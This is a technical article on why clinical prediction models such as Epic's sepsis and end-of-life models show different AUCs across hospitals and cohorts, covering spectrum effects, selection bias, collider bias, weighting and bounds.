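Spectrum effects can be large. In one study of exercise testing for coronary artery disease, a positive result multiplied the odds of disease by 17.0 in people with a systolic blood pressure of 100 to 140, but by 3.8 in people with higher pressure. The article on the spectrum effect also gives a hypothetical test for bacterial infection. Its sensitivity and specificity are both 97% when researchers compare infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with people attending an orthopaedic clinic. In the general population, they are 72% and 92%. For a yes/no test, these figures give AUCs of 0.97 and 0.82. The orthopaedic patients are easier to distinguish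 from infected patients because few of them have anything resembling a throat infection.

### When comorbidity changes what a predictor means

Creatinine is a blood marker of kidney function. In a previously healthy person, a high level may be a sign that sepsis is damaging the kidneys. In someone with chronic kidney disease, the same level may be usual and therefore only weak evidence of sepsis. A model that gives creatinine the same weight in both people will be wrong about at least one of them. If chronic kidney disease is more common at the new hospital, the result is a concept shift, unless the model includes kidney disease and allows it to change the effect of creatinine.

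Austin and Steyerberg's formula can give the same AUC for less informative predictors as for a narrower spread. Suppose s is still 1.0 in the new cohort, but the predictors are less informative there and the calibration slope is 0.7. The AUC is Φ(0.7 × 1.0/√2) = 0.69, the same as for a calibrated model with s = 0.7. The AUC therefore can't show whether the patients are more alike, or are as varied as before but the model exaggerates the differences between them.

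Some evidence suggests that predictors of sepsis behave differently in different parts of a hospital. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* examined nine services at one institution. In the emergency department, 95.1% of clinical variables had a statistically significant association with sepsis, compared with 37.7% in intensive care. In some services, creatinine, white cell counts and C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, did not distinguish patients with sepsis from those without it. Only lactate was associated with sepsis in all nine services.

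Those percentages probably overstate the difference. Statistical significance depends on the number of patients as well as the strength of the association, so a small service will have fewer significant variables even if the biology is identical. The machine-learning models in the study also maintained their performance better across services than simple scores with fixed rules. This may be because they could use combinations of variables, though the percentages alone can't show that.

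### The first Epic sepsis model at nine hospitals

The best-known evidence on comorbidity and the AUC comes from version 1 of Epic's sepsis model. In *Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance of a Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Lyons, Hofford and colleagues (2023) applied the same formula at nine hospitals in one American network, covering more than 800,000 encounters from January 2020 to June 2022. Patel and colleagues later obtained each hospital's figures from the research team.

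| Hospital | Encounters | Sepsis incidence | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 172,929 | 4.0% | 0.72 |
| I | 34,065 | 4.8% | 0.72 |
| G | 40,571 | 5.2% | 0.66 |
| H | 33,958 | 6.5% | 0.60 |
| F | 54,206 | 7.2% | 0.69 |
| D | 64,154 | 7.7% | 0.69 |
| E | 74,963 | 8.2% | 0.70 |
| A | 233,875 | 12.0% | 0.54 |
| B | 97,996 | 12.1% | 0.56 |

The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with multiple conditions and more patients with cancer. The researchers suggested that sepsis may be hard to distinguish from other illness in sicker patients, which would be a spectrum effect. They concluded that such models may be most useful at hospitals whose patients are less severely ill.

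The pattern depends heavily on two hospitals, A and B. The correlation between incidence and AUC is −0.80 across all nine hospitals but only −0.21 without these two. Hospital H, with an incidence of 6.5%, had an AUC of 0.60, which was lower than the AUC at three hospitals with more sepsis. Sampling error can't explain these exceptions, because each hospital had tens of thousands of encounters. Nine hospitals are too few to separate the effects of sepsis incidence, multiple conditions and cancer, which tend to occur together at referral centres. The study period also coincided with the COVID-19 pandemic, which may have affected some hospitals more than others.

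A narrower spread of risk can't fully explain the worst results either. If the model had been calibrated at every hospital, an AUC of 0.72 would imply an s of 0.82, and hospital A's AUC of 0.54 would imply an s of 0.14. A patient at hospital A one standard deviation above the average would then have only 1.3 times the odds of sepsis of a patient one standard deviation below it. Risk is very unlikely to have varied so little across a quarter of a million encounters at a large hospital. More likely, the model's predictors meant something different there, or other illnesses resembled sepsis so closely that the scores carried little information. Hospitals A and B may well have had a more difficult mix of patients, but the model also suited them poorly.

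High incidence doesn't always go with a low AUC. Patel and colleagues also list a study of Epic's deterioration model at the University of Michigan. The model's AUC was 0.80 both in patients with COVID-19 and in those without, although deterioration was about five times as common in the COVID-19 group (20.6% against 4.2%).

### Version 2 at four health systems

Wong and colleagues found a similar pattern for version 2 of the sepsis model. Its AUC was lower at the two tertiary centres, which receive complicated cases from other hospitals, than at Emory and MetroHealth. Emory is a group of academic and community hospitals, and MetroHealth is a hospital that serves many poor and uninsured patients.

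| | Michigan (tertiary) | Oregon (tertiary) | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis incidence | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| Median number of scores per encounter | 93 | 83 | 16 | 11 |
| AUC, one score per encounter | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUC, every score, sepsis at any later time in the stay | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.83 |

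Wong and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the complexity of the patients, but the sites also differed in when sepsis began and how long patients stayed. Sepsis is probably easier to detect in patients who arrive with an infection than in those who develop one after a week in hospital, and at Emory and MetroHealth most cases began in the emergency department. Half of all encounters at those two sites lasted about five hours or less, which left little time for false alarms in patients without sepsis. The higher AUCs at the non-tertiary sites also depend partly on how the study calculated them. When the researchers evaluated every score against sepsis at any later time in the stay, Emory's AUC fell to 0.76, below Oregon's 0.79.

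Because the model was trained locally, the four AUCs also belong to four somewhat different models. If anything, local training seems to have reduced the differences between sites, since the AUCs of version 1, which used one fixed formula, varied almost twice as much on the same encounters. The sites also differed in how many patients with sepsis the study excluded because they had no early blood count. The results are compatible with an effect of comorbidity, but four sites with this many differences are too few to estimate its size.

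### One health system, several kinds of patient

Comparisons within a single health system avoid some of these problems. Dutta and colleagues silently tested one locally trained version 2 model at Mass General Brigham and reported its AUC for each type of encounter. The figures below use the Sepsis-3 definition.

| Type of encounter | Encounters | Sepsis | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency department visit without admission | 135,163 | 0.3% | 0.92 |
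| Admission after an operation | 9,704 | 2.2% | 0.84 |
| Direct admission | 8,983 | 10.2% | 0.80 |
| Admission from the emergency department | 43,247 | 10.0% | 0.75 |
| All encounters, including 1,397 obstetric admissions | 198,494 | 2.9% | 0.89 |

A hospital that tests the model only on patients admitted from its emergency department should expect an AUC nearer 0.75 than the reported 0.89. This is a relative change of −36%, measured from the chance level of 0.5, and it can occur even if the model, the health system and the definition of sepsis are all the same.

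The mixed-cohort formula explains how the overall AUC can be so much higher. Only about 20% of all pairs consist of two patients with the same type of encounter. More than half consist of a patient with sepsis who was admitted from the emergency department and a patient without sepsis who went home. Calculated from the published figures, the average concordance between patients with different types of encounter must be about 0.92. Much of the model's apparent accuracy therefore comes from distinguishing people ill enough to stay in hospital from people who aren't, which the emergency department doctors had to do anyway.

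The AUC also fell as urgency on arrival increased, from 0.95 in the less urgent group to 0.74 in patients who needed immediate attention. When Dutta and colleagues evaluated every score with an eight-hour window, the AUC was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. They call this "risk compression", meaning that sicker patients have uniformly high risks, which are harder to rank. This explanation is plausible because doctors admit patients partly on the basis of the same vital signs and blood results that the model uses, and selecting people with high scores narrows the range of scores.

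But Dutta and colleagues did not report calibration for each type of encounter, so their results can't rule out a concept shift, such as the weaker associations in intensive care described above. The timing of sepsis doesn't easily explain the difference in AUC. Direct admissions had a higher AUC than admissions from the emergency department (0.80 against 0.75), but would have had a lower one if late sepsis were always harder to predict, because their sepsis began a median of 35.0 hours after arrival, compared with 2.9 hours.

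The type of hospital made little difference to the AUC, which was 0.88 at academic centres, 0.90 at community hospitals and 0.89 at small rural ones, although the incidence of sepsis ranged from 3.9% down to 0.9%. This counts against the idea that tertiary centres are inherently difficult for the model. The mix of patients in the validation cohort seems to matter more, especially how many have minor problems. Including or excluding emergency visits without admission could change the AUC more than moving the study to a different type of hospital.

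### The end-of-life index in older adults and in cancer patients

Epic's end-of-life index uses age, blood results, medication and comorbidities to predict death within a year. Its AUC was 0.82 in people aged 65 or older and 0.73 in people with metastatic cancer, both below the 0.89 that Epic reported. Both cohorts are narrower than the general adult population, but the two drops in AUC probably have different causes.

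Everyone in the older cohort is at least 65, so age varies much less than it does among all adults. Since age is one of the index's predictors, one would expect a lower AUC even if the model still works. The limited evidence on risk supports the view that it does. Of the older people with a score of 45 or more, which Epic labels high risk, 22% died within a year, close to the 25% that Epic had reported for this group.

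Gensheimer, Lu and Ramchandran (2025), in *Comparison of 1-year mortality predictions from vendor-supplied versus academic model*, studied people attending Stanford's cancer clinics, 23% of whom died within a year. In the high-risk group, 38% died. Among those with lower scores, 14% died, compared with about 1.5% of the index's whole development population. That difference could be partly because cancer patients' scores tend to be higher within each band, but a third of the patients had scores of 18 or less, so the index probably underestimated the risk for many of them. Epic warns in its documentation that the index may suit cancer patients less well because it doesn't include cancer stage. Even so, Epic had reported an AUC of 0.86 for people with cancer, far above 0.73.

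Stage alone would not have helped much at Stanford, where every patient already had metastatic disease. Gensheimer and colleagues also tested Stanford's own cancer model on the same patients, and its AUC was 0.82. That model had a considerable advantage because it uses 4,279 predictors, including phrases from doctors' notes and radiology reports, and was trained on patients from the same institution. Still, its AUC shows that the patients' risks differed enough to rank. The patients were similar mainly in the characteristics that the index measures. When a model has a low AUC in a uniform cohort, testing a second model on the same patients can show whether better predictions are possible.

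## What happens when only patients with available raw data are kept?

Retesting a model often requires raw data, such as heart tracings, scans, laboratory values or doctors' notes, so the new cohort includes only patients who have them. If those patients differ from the rest, the AUC can change even when the hospital, the disease and the model are the same. Often the model is still sound and only the case-mix has changed, but some kinds of selection can make a good predictor look useless.

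### Where patients drop out

A waveform is the continuous signal from a bedside monitor, such as an electrocardiogram (ECG). Different patients drop out at each step needed to make waveforms available to researchers. A clinician has to order the monitoring, a machine has to record the signal, and the hospital has to archive the file. Someone then has to link the file to the patient's clinical record, and the database's owners have to release it.

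Doctors mostly place arterial catheters, which measure blood pressure beat by beat, in patients they expect to be unstable. *Actionwave* (2026) counted the signals in 2,679 waveform records from MIMIC-III, a version of the Boston intensive care database. Of these records, 97.4% included an ECG, 49.6% included arterial pressure, and 17.8% included central venous pressure, which requires a catheter in a large vein. A model that needs all three signals can therefore be tested on fewer than one in five of these records.

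Whether a patient's raw data are recorded depends on equipment and local habits. *Respiratory mechanics and patient–ventilator interaction dataset from the ICU* covers 155 patients at a Spanish hospital, all in beds fitted with a particular recording system. Staff assigned beds by availability and patients' needs, so these patients may not be typical. The developers of a system that recommends sepsis treatment excluded entire hospitals that didn't record the real-time rates of infusion pumps, and they acknowledge in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019) that this could bias the sample.

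Archiving raw data, linking them to clinical records and releasing them can exclude most of the remaining patients. MIMIC-III covers 46,476 patients, according to *Severe fluctuation in mean perfusion pressure is associated with increased risk*, but only 10,282 of them (22%) have waveforms matched to their clinical records. *Predicting Clinical Outcomes with Waveform LSTMs* (2025) attributes the small number to de-identification. Such losses may have little to do with how ill patients were, although they could be concentrated in certain years or wards.

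Researchers then apply their own quality rules. *PulseDB*, a dataset for estimating blood pressure without a cuff, required three simultaneous signals and kept 4,941 of 22,317 MIMIC-III records. *Forecasting intracranial hypertension using multi-scale waveform metrics* (2019) started with 1,586 recordings of pressure inside the skull. Of these, 123 had at least 24 hours of data with few gaps, and 66 of those had a matching clinical record.

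Requiring a minimum recording length removes people who die or recover quickly, and a limit on noise or irregular heartbeats can remove the sickest patients. *Augmented Oscillations in QT Interval Duration Predict Mortality Post Myocardial Infarction* excluded 46 of 941 heart attack patients because of poor signals or too many irregular beats. Ten of the 46 died (22%), compared with 62 of the 895 who were kept (7%), so the exclusions removed 5% of the patients but 14% of the deaths. *Body temperature as a dynamic host-response biomarker in sepsis* also reports higher mortality and shorter intensive care stays among excluded patients.

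Clinicians tend to order tests more often for sicker patients, but data-quality rules often exclude more of these patients than healthier ones. A cohort with raw data may therefore be sicker or healthier than the original, depending on which filters the researchers applied.

### Selection on the outcome or on the predictors

Let S = 1 for patients with usable raw data. The effect on the AUC depends on what determines S.

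Suppose a hospital archives the scans of everyone who died and of a random tenth of the survivors. Selection then depends on the outcome alone:

P(S = 1 | X, Y) = P(S = 1 | Y), so P(X | Y, S = 1) = P(X | Y)

If whether a patient's scans were archived depends only on whether the patient died, then keeping only patients with archived scans changes the death rate but leaves the AUC the same, apart from chance. This is a label shift, as in a case-control study. But the model's predicted risks will be too low if scans were archived more often for patients who died. For example, if 10% of all patients died and their scans were ten times as likely to be archived, 53% of the patients with archived scans died, and the predicted risks will be far too low for this group.

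Selection may instead depend only on the model's predictors:

P(S = 1 | X, Y) = P(S = 1 | X), so P(Y | X, S = 1) = P(Y | X)

Keeping only patients with available raw data is a covariate shift, so only the case-mix changes. In the earlier made-up example, 30% of patients had a comorbidity that raised their average risk from 2% to 20%. Suppose raw data exist for 90% of patients with the comorbidity and 20% of those without it. Out of every 100 patients, 27 with the comorbidity and 14 without it remain.

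| | All patients | Patients with raw data |
|---|---|---|
| Share with the comorbidity | 30% | 66% |
| Average risk with the comorbidity | 20% | 20% |
| Average risk without it | 2% | 2% |
| Prevalence of the outcome | 7.4% | 13.9% |
| AUC | 0.85 | 0.79 |

The AUC falls by 0.06, a relative change of about −17%, even though every predicted risk is still correct. That relative loss equals the median for "distantly related" cohorts in the Tufts registry, but these patients come from the same hospital as the original cohort.

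The same filter can also raise the AUC. If only 5% of a hospital's patients had the comorbidity, keeping 90% of those with it and 20% of those without it would raise the proportion with the comorbidity to 19% and the AUC from 0.78 to 0.84.

### Selection on both

Selection can also depend on the predictors and the outcome together. This often happens because doctors act on suspicions that they don't record.

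In the first section's blood marker example, with 1,000 patients, the disease is present in 30% of those with a raised marker and 5% of those with a normal one. A re-analysis needs scans, and doctors scan 90% of patients with a raised marker. When the marker is normal, they order a scan mainly if something else worries them, such as how the patient looks. Among patients with a normal marker, they therefore scan 80% of those with the disease and 10% of those without it.

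| | All patients, disease | All patients, no disease | Scanned, disease | Scanned, no disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marker raised | 60 | 140 | 54 | 126 |
| Marker normal | 40 | 760 | 32 | 76 |

Among scanned patients, 30% have the disease whether the marker is raised or normal, and the AUC falls from 0.72 to 0.50. The marker looks uninformative because scanned patients with a normal marker usually had some other sign of disease. Calibration also looks poor, since the model predicts a 5% risk for these patients and 30% of them have the disease. A validator would probably conclude that there was a concept shift, even though the model's predictions are exactly right for the hospital's patients as a whole.

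Epidemiologists call this collider bias. In a causal diagram, a collider is a variable that two arrows point to. Here the collider is the scan, because the marker and the disease both affect it, the disease through the symptoms that worry the doctor. Keeping only patients with one value of a collider can hide a real association between its causes or create a false one.

For a yes/no predictor, the size of the distortion is easy to calculate. Let s₁₁ be the proportion kept among patients with both the predictor and the outcome, s₁₀ the proportion among those with only the predictor, s₀₁ among those with only the outcome, and s₀₀ among those with neither. Then

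odds ratio among those kept = true odds ratio × (s₁₁ × s₀₀) / (s₁₀ × s₀₁)

In the example, the true odds ratio is 8.1 and the factor is (0.9 × 0.1)/(0.9 × 0.8) = 0.125, so the odds ratio among the kept patients is 1.0. The factor is 1 when selection depends only on the predictor or only on the outcome. It can also exceed 1, which makes the predictor look better than it is.

An AUC of 0.50 is misleading if the model is meant to help doctors decide whom to scan. If they would use it only after ordering a scan, 0.50 is the relevant figure, because the marker adds nothing to the information they used to order the scan.

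Real examples are hard to find, because researchers rarely have data on the patients they excluded. *Leveraging electronic health record data to evidence collider stratification bias* (Ueland, Basnet and colleagues, 2026) used records from Vanderbilt University Medical Center to study tears of the rotator cuff, the tendons around the shoulder. It compared patients with a tear to controls without one, once requiring shoulder imaging and once not. People usually have imaging because their shoulder hurts, so controls with imaging tend to have other shoulder problems, some of which are more common in people with diabetes.

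When the researchers required imaging, the share of controls with type 1 diabetes rose from 1% to 4%, while the share among patients with tears stayed at about 3%. Without the requirement, diabetes was associated with about twice the odds of a tear (odds ratio 2.19 when diagnosis codes identified the tears). With it, the association disappeared (odds ratio about 0.9). When the researchers also excluded everyone without a recorded body mass index, the odds ratio fell to 0.76 (confidence interval 0.59 to 0.98), so diabetes appeared to protect against tears.

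The association between body mass index and tears hardly changed, so the same filter can distort one predictor's association while leaving another's nearly unchanged. Ueland and colleagues did not calculate AUCs. But a model fitted to all patients, with a positive weight for diabetes, would rank people with diabetes too high in a cohort with imaging.

### Are patients with fuller records sicker?

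Patients with more data are often sicker, because illness leads to more tests and records. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, studied 10,000 patients who had an anaesthetic at three New York hospitals. They measured health by the anaesthetist's rating because it didn't depend on how complete the record was. Ratings in their sample ran from class 1 (healthy) to class 4 (illness that is a constant threat to life). They then counted the days in the previous year on which each patient had at least one laboratory result.

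After adjustment for age, diagnosis, procedure and other factors, patients in class 4 had 5.05 times as many days with laboratory results as those in class 1, and 6.85 times as many days with medication orders. A quarter of all patients had no laboratory results, so a study that required even one would have excluded them.

Some patients have full records for reasons other than illness. Women with a diagnosis related to pregnancy or childbirth averaged 6.3 days with laboratory results, compared with 3.3 for people with tumours. This may be why the unadjusted average for class 4 (9.4 days) is only about three times that for class 1 (2.9 days). Selecting patients who were tested often could therefore raise the share of both healthy young women and very ill patients, which would widen the spread of risk.

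"Complete" can also mean that a patient gets most of their care in one place. *The impact of electronic health record discontinuity on prediction modeling* (Kar, Bessette et al., 2023) studied older patients of two Massachusetts hospital networks and linked their records to Medicare insurance claims, which also cover care elsewhere. An algorithm used signs such as routine check-ups and repeated visits to the same doctor to predict how much of each patient's care the network's records contained. The researchers called the 20% with the highest predictions high-continuity patients.

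Patients with available raw data were healthier. In the network used for validation, 4.5% of them died within a year, compared with 9.1% of the rest. Requiring regular primary care selected people less likely to die, although requiring many laboratory results would probably have selected sicker patients.

Split records are also missing outcomes. The networks' own records contained 55% to 66% of the strokes, heart attacks and major bleeds in high-continuity patients, but only 21% to 28% of those in other patients. The table shows AUCs in the validation network, with a separate model for each group of patients.

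| Patients | Outcome within a year | AUC, outcomes from the network's records | AUC, outcomes from records and claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| High continuity | Heart attack or stroke | 0.835 | 0.802 |
| Low continuity | Heart attack or stroke | 0.750 | 0.659 |
| High continuity | Death | 0.848 | 0.849 |
| Low continuity | Death | 0.744 | 0.743 |

For heart attack and stroke in low-continuity patients, the incomplete outcomes raised the apparent AUC by 0.09, probably because patients who often visit the network have more of their diagnoses and later heart attacks and strokes recorded there. The AUC would then partly reflect how well the model predicts who will return to the network. The AUC for death barely changed, probably because the network's records contained at least 80% of deaths. A re-analysis with better outcome data can therefore find a lower AUC because the original one was too high.

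The same rule can select patients differently at two hospitals. In *Biases in Race and Ethnicity Introduced by Filtering Electronic Health Records*, Acitores Cortina, Fatapour and colleagues (2025) applied 19 common filters, one at a time, to four databases with about 12 million patients in total. The table shows the share of patients left after filtering at two American medical centres.

| Requirement | Cedars-Sinai | Columbia |
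|---|---|---|
| At least one diagnosis | 41% | 72% |
| At least one medication | 33% | 35% |
| At least one outpatient visit | 73% | 41% |
| Records spanning six years | 18% | 44% |

At Cedars-Sinai, 16 of the 19 filters removed a significantly larger share of Black patients than of white patients. Copying the original study's completeness rule therefore doesn't guarantee a comparable cohort. Acitores Cortina and colleagues did not test whether the filters changed any model's performance.

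### Early blood counts and arterial lines

The 2026 validation of Epic's second sepsis model found AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92 at four health systems. On Epic's advice, Wong and colleagues discarded scores from the first hour of a visit if no blood count was available yet, because such scores had been erratic. This left no usable score for patients who met the criteria for sepsis within that hour without a blood count, so the researchers excluded them.

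| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis cases excluded | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |
| Sepsis incidence before exclusion | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| Sepsis incidence after exclusion | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Sensitivity at the chosen threshold | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Sensitivity if excluded cases count as missed | 42% | 51% | 54% | 48% |

The last row is calculated from the published figures. The exclusion is reasonable for a study of early warning, since an alert can hardly come before sepsis that is evident on arrival. But it removed three times as large a share of cases at Michigan as at Emory, so it could explain part of the difference between their AUCs. Whether a patient is kept depends on the outcome, its timing and how quickly staff take blood. The study doesn't show how the model would have ranked the excluded patients.

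In *Development and external validation of a parsimonious lactate-to-diastolic blood pressure ratio model*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did test a score on some of the patients their filter excluded. The score predicts death within 28 days of septic shock. It divides blood lactate by diastolic blood pressure, measured through an arterial line in the half hour before a patient starts drugs to raise blood pressure. Of 2,581 eligible patients in MIMIC-IV, a later version of the Boston database, 1,619 had no such measurement, but 844 of these had cuff readings.

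| | Arterial line | Cuff only |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 962 | 844 |
| Died within 28 days | 26.0% | 48.6% |
| AUC | 0.714 | 0.633 |

The gap of 0.08 is nearly three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Patients without an arterial line were almost twice as likely to die, which is surprising if doctors place lines in the sickest patients. Some patients without a line may have deteriorated too fast for doctors to place one before the drugs started. Cuff readings varied more than arterial ones and may be less accurate, so the lower AUC could reflect different patients, poorer measurements or both.

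The AUC was 0.726 in the original cohort of 320 patients from Nanjing and 0.714 in the similar cohort. These results suggest that the score transfers well to other patients with arterial lines, but neither study tested it in patients without them. Li and colleagues sensibly restrict the score to patients who already have an arterial line.

### Outcomes that depend on a test

Sometimes the missing data are the outcomes, which researchers can see only for people whom someone chose to test. Computer scientists call this problem "selective labels". If a doctor never measured a patient's troponin, researchers can't tell from the record whether it was high. Counting untested patients as healthy mislabels some of them, while dropping them limits the cohort to patients whose doctors suspected enough to order the test.

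*ECG-LabWAS* (2026) shows how this can distort predictions. Its model estimates from an ECG whether a blood test would be abnormal. For C-reactive protein, the researchers set the threshold so that the share of positive predictions matched the share of high results among patients whose doctors had ordered the test. The model then classified about 60% of all MIMIC-IV admissions as having high C-reactive protein. That is probably too many, since doctors usually order the test when they suspect inflammation.

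Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, developed a correction and tested it on eICU, a database of more than 200,000 intensive care admissions from many American hospitals. They trained a model at one hospital and estimated its error at three others whose patients differed. The outcomes were high BNP, high troponin, high creatine kinase (a sign of muscle damage) and low blood oxygen. Each was known only for patients whose doctor ordered the test within the first 12 or 24 hours.

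One method gives more weight to tested patients who resemble the untested ones, and reweights the original hospital's patients to resemble the new hospital's. It also uses a second model to predict the error from patients' characteristics. The weights and the second model can each compensate for small mistakes in the other, which statisticians call double robustness.

The researchers first simulated outcomes for real eICU patients so they knew the right answer. In this simulation, older patients had a higher risk but were less likely to have a recorded outcome. The combined method had the least bias at all three hospitals, while a method correcting only for differences between hospitals did worse as testing became more selective. With the real test results, the uncorrected error estimate was well below the corrected one for BNP at two hospitals and for low oxygen at one.

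Nobody knows the true error in the real data, because the untested patients have no test results. Ulichney and Coston measured the average distance between predicted risk and outcome, so their results don't show how far the AUC would change. The correction assumes that the recorded characteristics explain who gets tested. That is doubtful here, because the model used demographics, admission details and type of unit, but doctors often order a BNP test after noticing breathlessness or swollen legs. When the researchers simulated an unrecorded factor that affected both testing and the outcome, every method became biased.

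Testing habits also carry information that a model can use. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* predicts death in intensive care from laboratory tests in the first 24 hours. Its model also learns when staff order tests and which of 21 tests they choose. After training on weekday admissions, it performed better on weekend admissions than models that ignored these patterns. This result goes against the common advice to remove such information because testing habits differ between hospitals. But the change from weekdays to weekends at one hospital is small. At a hospital that runs all 21 tests on everyone, the choice of tests would give no information about a patient's condition.

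### Comparing included and excluded patients

A flow diagram should give the number of patients lost at each step and separate clinical exclusions from missing data. *Cardiac autonomic function score* does this for 595 patients in a cardiac intensive care unit in Munich. The score is intended for patients with a normal heart rhythm, so 161 were excluded. Another 79 had missing or insufficient recordings, leaving 355. The relevant loss is 79 of the 434 patients the score was intended for, or 18%. Death counts at each step would also show whether the losses included a disproportionate number of deaths.

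Readers need a table comparing included and excluded patients by age, comorbidity, severity and outcome to tell which kinds of patients the selection favored. *From Manual Search to Artificial Intelligence*, a study of people with chronic hives, found no recorded prescription for 29.7% of diagnosed patients. It did not systematically compare patients with and without usable records, and it reports that the direction of any bias is unknown.

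Similar averages in the included and excluded patients are only partly reassuring, because the table can't show clinicians' unrecorded suspicions. A stronger check is to run a simpler model on both groups, using predictors that everyone has, such as age, vital signs and diagnoses. This requires outcomes for the excluded patients, but deaths are often recorded even when waveforms are not.

In the comorbidity example, a model that uses only the comorbidity predicts a 20% risk for patients who have it and 2% for the rest. Its AUC is 0.78 among all patients and 0.67 among those with raw data, so the filter alone can lower an AUC. The observed risks remain 20% and 2% after filtering, which suggests that selection changed only the case-mix. In the scan example, the risk for patients with a normal marker is 5% among all patients and 30% among those scanned. This difference shows that selection depended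 on both the predictors and the outcome.

### Weighting by the probability of selection

If researchers know enough about the excluded patients, they can estimate what the AUC would have been in the full cohort. Inverse-probability weighting starts with a model of π(Z), the probability that a patient with characteristics Z has raw data. Each included patient then gets the weight w = 1/π(Z), and the AUC becomes a weighted average over pairs:

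weighted AUC = Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢ wⱼ cᵢⱼ / Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢ wⱼ

Here i runs over the patients with the outcome, j runs over those without it, and cᵢⱼ is the pair's usual score of 1, ½ or 0. In the comorbidity example, included patients with the comorbidity get a weight of 1/0.9 = 1.11 and the others get 1/0.2 = 5. The 27 patients with the comorbidity then count as 30 and the 14 without it count as 70, and the AUC returns to 0.85.

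Weighting makes the estimate less precise because a few patients represent many. A common approximation for the effective sample size is (Σw)²/Σw², where w is each patient's weight. In the example, it is 26 for every 41 included patients.

The method also needs strong assumptions. Every kind of patient must have some chance of being included, since weighting cannot make up for a group that is entirely missing. The model for π(Z) must be accurate, especially where the probabilities are small. Z must also contain everything that affects both selection and the outcome, except factors whose effect the variables in Z already capture.

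That last assumption fails in the scan example. Doctors scanned 90% of patients with a raised marker and 13.5% of those with a normal one, so weights based on the marker are 1.11 and 7.4. These weights restore the original numbers of patients with raised and normal markers, but 30% of the weighted patients with a normal marker still have the disease, and the AUC stays at 0.50. A record of the doctors' suspicions could have solved the problem, provided they had scanned some patients who didn't worry them.

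Researchers can instead use multiple imputation, which fills in missing values several times from the recorded ones and combines the results. In Ueland and colleagues' study, imputing body mass index largely corrected the distortion from dropping patients with no recorded value, but could not correct the effect of requiring imaging. Imputation is also hard when a whole scan or waveform is missing. *Exploring the impact of selection bias in observational studies of COVID-19* found in simulations that selection can distort associations unpredictably, and recommends considering both methods as sensitivity analyses.

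### Bounds

When the assumptions are doubtful, researchers can calculate the lowest and highest AUC the full cohort could have had. Suppose the AUC among included patients is A, and selection removed a proportion m of the patients with the outcome and none of the others. The full cohort's AUC would be lowest, at (1 − m)A, if every missing patient had a lower predicted risk than everyone without the outcome, and highest, at (1 − m)A + m, if they all had a higher one.

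The table applies this to the patients with sepsis who were excluded from the Epic validation, on the assumption that no patients without sepsis were excluded. The middle row shows the result if the model had ranked the excluded cases no better than chance.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Lowest possible | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
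| Excluded cases ranked at chance | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Highest possible | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.94 |

The published confidence intervals, at most 0.02 wide, don't include this uncertainty. Even the order of the sites isn't certain. MetroHealth has the highest published AUC, but it would fall behind Emory if the model ranked the excluded cases no better than chance.

The bounds on the full-cohort AUC are much wider when patients without the outcome are missing too. In the comorbidity example, raw data exist for 77% of patients with the outcome and 38% of those without it, so researchers can compare only 29% of all pairs. The AUC in the full cohort could then be anywhere from 0.23 to 0.94. If the model would correctly order 60% to 90% of the remaining pairs, the range narrows to 0.66 to 0.87. Researchers should justify that assumption with evidence, such as the simpler model's AUC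 among the excluded patients.

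## Did the patients change, or does the model no longer fit?

If an AUC gap remains after the checks on definitions and chance, the new patients' risks may be more or less spread out than the original patients' were, or the predicted risks may be wrong for the new patients. Validators can often tell which explanation applies using only the new cohort, the model's formula and a few figures from the original paper.

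Debray and colleagues propose three steps: measure how different the cohorts are, measure the model's performance in the new cohort, and interpret the two results together. Most validation studies do only the second step.

### How different are the cohorts?

A team with patient records from both cohorts can pool them and fit a membership model, a logistic regression that predicts which cohort each patient came from. Its inputs should include at least the original model's predictors and the outcome. If the membership model's AUC is 0.5, the cohorts are indistinguishable on those variables. A higher AUC means they differ more.

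The membership AUC doesn't show whether the prediction model's AUC should rise or fall. It also rises with differences between the cohorts that barely change the spread of risk. For example, 10% of the original patients used oral contraceptives, but nobody did in one of Debray and colleagues' cohorts. And if the membership model has no interaction terms, it can miss a change in how strongly a predictor is related to the outcome.

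The second measure is the mean and standard deviation of the linear predictor. Validators apply the published formula to each new patient and compare the mean and standard deviation of the results with the original cohort's. A larger standard deviation should raise the AUC if the model still fits. A higher mean indicates sicker patients, so prevalence should rise too. Debray and colleagues ask developers to report both figures routinely so that later teams can make this comparison without the original patients' records.

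### The thrombosis model in three new cohorts

The table shows the results of the first two steps for Debray and colleagues' thrombosis model. Calibration-in-the-large is the amount validators would have to add to every linear predictor to make the average predicted risk match the observed rate. It is negative when the predictions are too high.

| | Original | Primary care A | Primary care B | Secondary care |
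|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,295 | 791 | 1,028 | 1,756 |
| Prevalence | 22% | 16% | 13% | 23% |
| Membership AUC | – | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Mean linear predictor | −1.75 | −1.72 | −2.67 | −2.41 |
| Standard deviation of the linear predictor | 1.68 | 1.65 | 1.79 | 1.81 |
| Calibration-in-the-large | 0 | −0.52 | −0.05 | 0.64 |
| Calibration slope | 1 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 1.12 |
| AUC | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.85 |

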